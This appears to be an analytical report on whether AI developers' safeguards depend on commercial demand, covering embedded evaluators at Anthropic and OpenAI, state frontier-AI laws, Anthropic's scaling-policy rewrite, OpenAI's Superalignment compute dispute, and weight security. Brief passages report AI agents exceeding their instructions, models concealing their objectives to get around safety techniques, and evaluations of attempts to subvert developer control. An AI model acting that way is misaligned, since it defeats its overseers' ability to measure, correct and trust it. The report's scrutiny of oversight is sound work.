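On 15 October 2026, five days before METR's misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators would instead see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It also mentioned the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,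 in which companies had pledged to work with independent evaluators.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI also connected them with the Accord. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains models and uses them internally, stages that a buyer's certificate doesn't cover.

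The four assessors have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will study models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, since an audit should inform someone outside the company.

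| | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk staff use | Whatever OpenAI agrees to for each assessment |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it in set categories, such as customer data and model designs | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
| **Comment on redactions** | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo and Transluce can say how they affected their conclusions |
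| **Veto or delay** | Anthropic can't veto publication | OpenAI sees reports in advance and can request a delay |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff who take part. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public could therefore learn nothing from the pilot about internal models, which outsiders have had the least chance to examine.

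If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo's team something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Anthropic's terms look better as written, at least for METR. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The redactions in METR's November assessment fell under Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information, which is broader than the set categories in the October announcement. It isn't yet clear how the narrower terms will work when a finding depends on a valuable secret.

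Neither company said it made these arrangements because customers wanted them. Both had reputations to protect, because every week or two since late August the press had reported a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions. Competition also seems to have pushed OpenAI towards a safeguard that no customer had requested. Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but the company then announced a weaker version, for which Mowshowitz criticises it.

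### How independent are the auditors?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank.

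The last point is the most serious. METR criticized the Risk Report harshly, which is evidence that its friendship with the developer hasn't made it timid. But a company that can end the arrangement doesn't need to censor findings it dislikes, and an auditor that values its access may soften a judgement without noticing.

An experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, shows how much the terms of an audit can matter. The factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they visited polluted less. The researchers changed several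 things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

Under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, the company being audited pays the auditor, as in the original system in Gujarat. METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem, because METR relies on donations and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But the developer still chooses its assessors, and nobody repeats the assessors' measurements.

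Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes borrowing established auditing practices from other dangerous industries. The developer would make specific safety claims, and the evaluator would try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. That would make it harder to pass an audit by showing only that a process exists. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. The published terms don't oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to stop anything because of what an assessor finds.

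### From voluntary frameworks to state law

California, New York and Illinois have begun to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Developers must also describe how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

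New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 hours, so the fine alone is a weak reason to comply, but bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws would be further reasons.

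Illinois goes further with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. Legally required audits have a clear advantage over a certificate, which a developer can forgo if customers stop asking for it. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors may see and what they compare it with. If auditors only check that a developer keeps the promises in its own published framework, developers with vague frameworks will pass most easily.

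These laws seem to have built on voluntary safety policies much more than on what corporate buyers wanted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks about catastrophic risk before California's SB 53 required one in much the same form. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 continue alongside the new laws and cover what customers care about.

Companies may have had commercial reasons to support the laws, since a developer that already has a framework loses little when its rivals have to write one. Amodei presents Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a sacrifice. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the company played a key role when AI regulation was very unpopular and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Both accounts could be true, because a company can make sacrifices to campaign for a law that later helps it.

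The laws also give a safeguard's supporters a new product justification, that the company needs it to comply with the law. But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic has written a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its own safety policy, which it has also revised. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, calls the compliance framework weaker than the policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Until the Illinois audits begin, none of the three laws requires a company to let an outsider check whether it keeps its promises.

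## What happens to safeguards that no customer pays for?

Customers have little reason to pay for many of the measures that might prevent a catastrophe. Hardly any business chooses a chatbot because its developer has promised to stop training the next one or devotes a fifth of its computing power to controlling systems that don't exist yet. This makes such measures a useful comparison group. If commercial value drives adoption, we would expect companies to adopt them later than filters and security certificates, spend less on them and drop them sooner.

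Safeguards that no customer pays for could also fare worse because many of them cost more or are technically harder. A dropped safeguard is therefore good evidence for the commercial explanation only if the company knew how to provide it and could have afforded it. The public record probably also overrepresents broken promises, because journalists take more interest in them than in kept ones.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

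Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Each time a model crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It defined the earlier sets in detail and left the later ones, ASL-4 and above, mostly undefined.

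Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks would adequately manage the risk if the whole industry adopted them. The company's own plans now appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade in public. One goal is to automate attacks on its own systems so that they find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty do. Another is to keep a central record of its important development work and use AI to search it for signs of misconduct by employees or models.

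Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 protections still apply after the change, including the weapons filter that the earlier policy had produced. According to TIME, the policy still provides for delaying development, but only if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This promise is much narrower than the earlier one because it lapses whenever a competitor catches up.

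Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but newer models were available before the trial ended. The second reason was a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models without collective action. Anthropic said it could have defined the missing safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

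None of these reasons is a lack of customer demand for the promise. The first is a scientific problem and the third is mostly about cost and difficulty, so the case supports the rival explanations at least as well as the commercial one. But competition makes the cost much higher. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. A company that halts alone loses customers and, by Kaplan's argument, does not prevent the catastrophe.

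*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is a defense of the rewrite by the Anthropic employee who led it and had pushed for it for about a year, and who felt that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". So a commitment made entirely because of catastrophic risk can cause distortion too. If a rule written in 2023 names a particular test or control, staff may have to satisfy it even after learning that something else would protect people better. The employee also concedes that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself and would pause on its own if it had to.

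*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Many expect Anthropic to keep making some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. The post also raises the question of why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

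In November 2026, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks. The delay counts against the most pessimistic version of this view, since it interfered with the business and no binding rule is known to have forced it. But Anthropic decided how long to wait, whereas under its old policy it was supposed to wait until the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic can also change its rules quickly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

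Anthropic kept its old promise at ASL-3, where it found the costs reasonable. It says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where keeping the promise might have meant stopping. The restructuring withdrew the rest of the promise, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI set a four-year target and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

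The promise was less generous than it sounded because it did not cover anything OpenAI acquired later. If a company with 100 chips promised a fifth of them and had 1,000 chips three years later, the 20 promised chips would then be only 2 percent of its total.

But in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. It had also never been clear how OpenAI would calculate the figure. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which was less than a year old. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it.

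OpenAI moved the remaining work into other research groups, where safety research continued. But two later teams with long-term aims did not last either. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had broken up its Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024, and moved its members elsewhere. OpenAI described that change as routine reorganisation.

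Leike worked on alignment both with and without a buyer, which allows a rare comparison. InstructGPT, which Leike helped create, made a product that customers preferred, and it spread to the whole industry. Leike's research on controlling future systems had no customers, and the team had trouble getting chips despite a public promise from OpenAI. OpenAI had the chips, and using them for safety experiments required no scientific breakthrough, so technical difficulty does not explain why it refused the team's requests.

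Cost might explain them, since InstructGPT needed little computation and a fifth of a company's chips is a far bigger request. Personal conflict is another possible explanation. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Altman returned within days. After that, Sutskever's team might have lost influence whatever it worked on. The case still fits the commercial explanation better than Anthropic's policy change does, because Leike blamed products directly. He was a disappointed former employee, but Fortune's sources gave a similar account.

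### What the founders wrote to each other

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 over its turn towards profit. The dispute made old emails public, including some that OpenAI published in March 2024 to defend its conduct. The emails show how the founders combined safety with other aims before OpenAI had any customers.

In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to colleagues about whether a safety-minded laboratory should share its research, since openness might help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. Sutskever argued, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was fine not to share the science, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

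This is about as close as the public record comes to showing someone privately weigh a safeguard (secrecy) against a business need (hiring). Hiring took priority for the time being. Later the safety and business reasons stopped conflicting, since secrecy also keeps valuable methods from competitors. OpenAI became much less open, as Sutskever had expected, but that doesn't show which reason caused the change.

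In another email, from December 2018, Musk warned that OpenAI would be irrelevant next to Google's DeepMind without a dramatic change in its resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. If a laboratory can only make AI safer by staying near the front, then whatever pays for staying there seems to serve safety. A measure that slows the company can then look self-defeating to people who care about safety. A product justification covers almost everything the company sells, while a pause needs a special defence.

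These emails were written years before the safeguards discussed in most of this history, and the parties to the lawsuit chose which emails to release. They are evidence of how the founders reasoned, but not of why OpenAI refused a request for chips in 2023.

### Less time for testing

Testing a finished model delays its release, which is an example of what Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. Some testing is commercially useful, because a company wants to find embarrassing faults before its customers do. But customers have less reason to wait while experts check whether the model could help someone make a virus.

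OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days for some evaluations of its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. METR said it had tested o3, which OpenAI released that month, over a relatively short time.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable answer for some tests. If a program can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight, the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how well a company has tested it.

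This answer is weaker for faults that take time to discover. Suppose testers take two months on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day they look. Their chance of finding it is about 95 percent in six months but only 11 percent in one week. To get the same chance in a week, their tools would have to make them about 26 times faster. Some studies can't be hurried at all, such as a laboratory trial that tests whether people do better at real biological work with an AI model.

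Google faced a similar complaint in spring 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. It said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. Google may well have done the tests on time, but outsiders couldn't check them while people were already using the model.

That April, OpenAI also wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Like Anthropic's narrower promise to delay, this clause makes a safeguard depend on what competitors do. Competitive pressure explains these clauses better than technical difficulty does, because neither company added its condition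 in response to testing or pausing becoming technically harder. The clauses are still weak evidence of what either company would do.

### Who might steal a model

Customers and investors want a model's weights protected from criminals and rival companies, so developers have a strong commercial reason to pay for that protection. The catastrophic-risk justification concerns theft by a foreign intelligence agency that wants the model for its own weapons programme. Such an agency is a much more capable thief, and stopping it costs far more.

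When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it specified which thieves the security standard covered.

| Possible thief | Commercial reason for protection | Covered in May 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies** | Strong, because theft could cost the company its lead | Yes |
| **State hackers using broad, untargeted methods** | Strong, because the same defences stop criminals | Yes |
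| **Employees who can't get access to systems that process the weights** | Strong, as at any company with trade secrets | Yes |
| **Employees who have or can request that access** | Mixed, because strict checks slow down research | No |
| **State programmes that specifically target Anthropic** | Weak compared with the cost | No |

To meet the standard, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, though it described these limits as preliminary. Because weights are very large, slowing the transfer gives the security team time to notice it. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days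 at a thousandth of that speed.

The standard's expected share of employees working on security was 5 to 10 percent, and Anthropic reported 5.2 percent. The company also counted SOC 2 and other certificates that business customers commonly require among its protections against catastrophe.

Anthropic left out targeted attacks by states because it expected further tests to confirm that models at this level would not add much to what a state can already do. That is a fairly good reason if the danger is an amateur with a biology degree. The reason gets weaker as models become able to speed up weapons research or AI development, because those abilities would help states too.

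The exclusion of some employees is harder to justify on technical grounds than the exclusion of state hackers, because defending against insiders is difficult but possible, and banks do it routinely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic introduced the employee exclusion about a week before the standard first applied to a model. The more likely obstacle is that researchers work faster with easy access to the weights. Version 3.0 of the policy partly corrected this. Mowshowitz reports that security must now protect against insider threats, and that Anthropic recommends that the industry extend this to threats from anyone up to the chief executive.

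The research organisation RAND describes five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND calls it "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from the national security community to reach it. A richer or more committed company would therefore also fail, so the lack of SL5 protection does not show whether commercial value matters. SL4, the level below, is a better test of that. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, which companies do not have to spend money on unless a government makes them rules.

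### When a company accepts a worse product

A few developers have knowingly made a product less capable, which a purely commercial company would avoid. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

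The share of tasks it failed therefore doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But its predecessor had failed 67 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model still far better at hacking than the old one. The measure probably makes some attacks harder without changing the overall danger much.

Removing training data suits Moonshot's business because people can download its models and switch off any filter on their own copies. A safeguard therefore has to be part of the model itself, and removing data is one of the few options left. A determined attacker could still try to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The removal also seems to have hurt Moonshot little commercially, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).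 Moonshot may have had reasons beyond preventing misuse, such as avoiding trouble with governments. Even so, no ordinary buyer asks for a lower score, so this is a counterexample to the idea that every safeguard needs a customer.

Anthropic's limits on how its models may be used have had more visible consequences. The company refused to let the US government use them for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns in its prospectus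 that customers may delay purchases, decline to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts.

The refusal concerns government power more than catastrophe as defined here, although autonomous weapons come close. It may also have won Anthropic some admirers among customers and recruits. Still, in the same month that Anthropic gave up a general promise about future models, it held to a specific restriction against one of the most powerful customers in the world. Anthropic controlled the restriction completely and could tell when a customer was asking it to cross the line. Neither was true of the thresholds in its old policy. This suggests that a safeguard that no customer pays for lasts longer when the rule is clear and the company can follow it without relying on others.

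### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus should be a good place to look for the commercial value of safety, because a company selling shares wants to mention every advantage it has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and regulation, damage its reputation and drive customers away. These risks give the company a financial reason to adopt any safeguard that works, including those customers never ask for. Amodei (2026) described a larger ambition in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that Anthropic had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on, in a "race to the top".

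Anthropic's IPO filing says that the company's safety positions could attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The filing also acknowledges that commercial goals and competitive pressure are factors in the company's safety decisions. This is an unusually direct statement of what motivates a developer, but it doesn't identify a safeguard that Anthropic changed for commercial reasons.

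Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, and its prospectus lists the risk that a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This should worry customers as well as safety researchers, but customers can't see the problem in the finished product, and fixing it might require Anthropic to use its models less in its own research, which would slow that research down.

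Anthropic doesn't plan to give up that speed on its own. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that any slowdown in development has to happen across the industry, and describes using AI to improve AI as central to the business plan. The company thinks it will lose to its rivals otherwise. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing of 2 November added that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Investors therefore learned from the same document that the company's business depends on the trend that might soon bring it to a safety threshold.

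The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) makes that contradiction its main charge. The organisation joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing a statement objecting that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "and yet races to build it first". Amodei would answer that leaving the technology to less careful developers is worse. Both positions assume that no single company will give up this advantage for safety, as one would expect when a safeguard is very expensive and has no paying customer.

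Anthropic's spending commitments make a pause even harder. Rijo reports that the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter. If Anthropic stopped selling a dangerous model for six months, its revenue would fall while much of what it owes stayed the same. Keeping a promise to halt would therefore cost the company far more now than when it was small and made the promise.

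Anthropic can afford such safeguards for now, since Mowshowitz puts its reserves at $131 billion. Its directors can also legally spend that money on safety, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and doesn't have to maximise its share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may value the stock less for that reason. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects and removes a majority of the board. But the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz thinks they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

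These arrangements allow the directors to pay for a safeguard that no customer wants, but don't oblige them to. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition from downloadable Chinese models that will probably answer anything. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material is a small sign that some of these competitors might set limits on their models.
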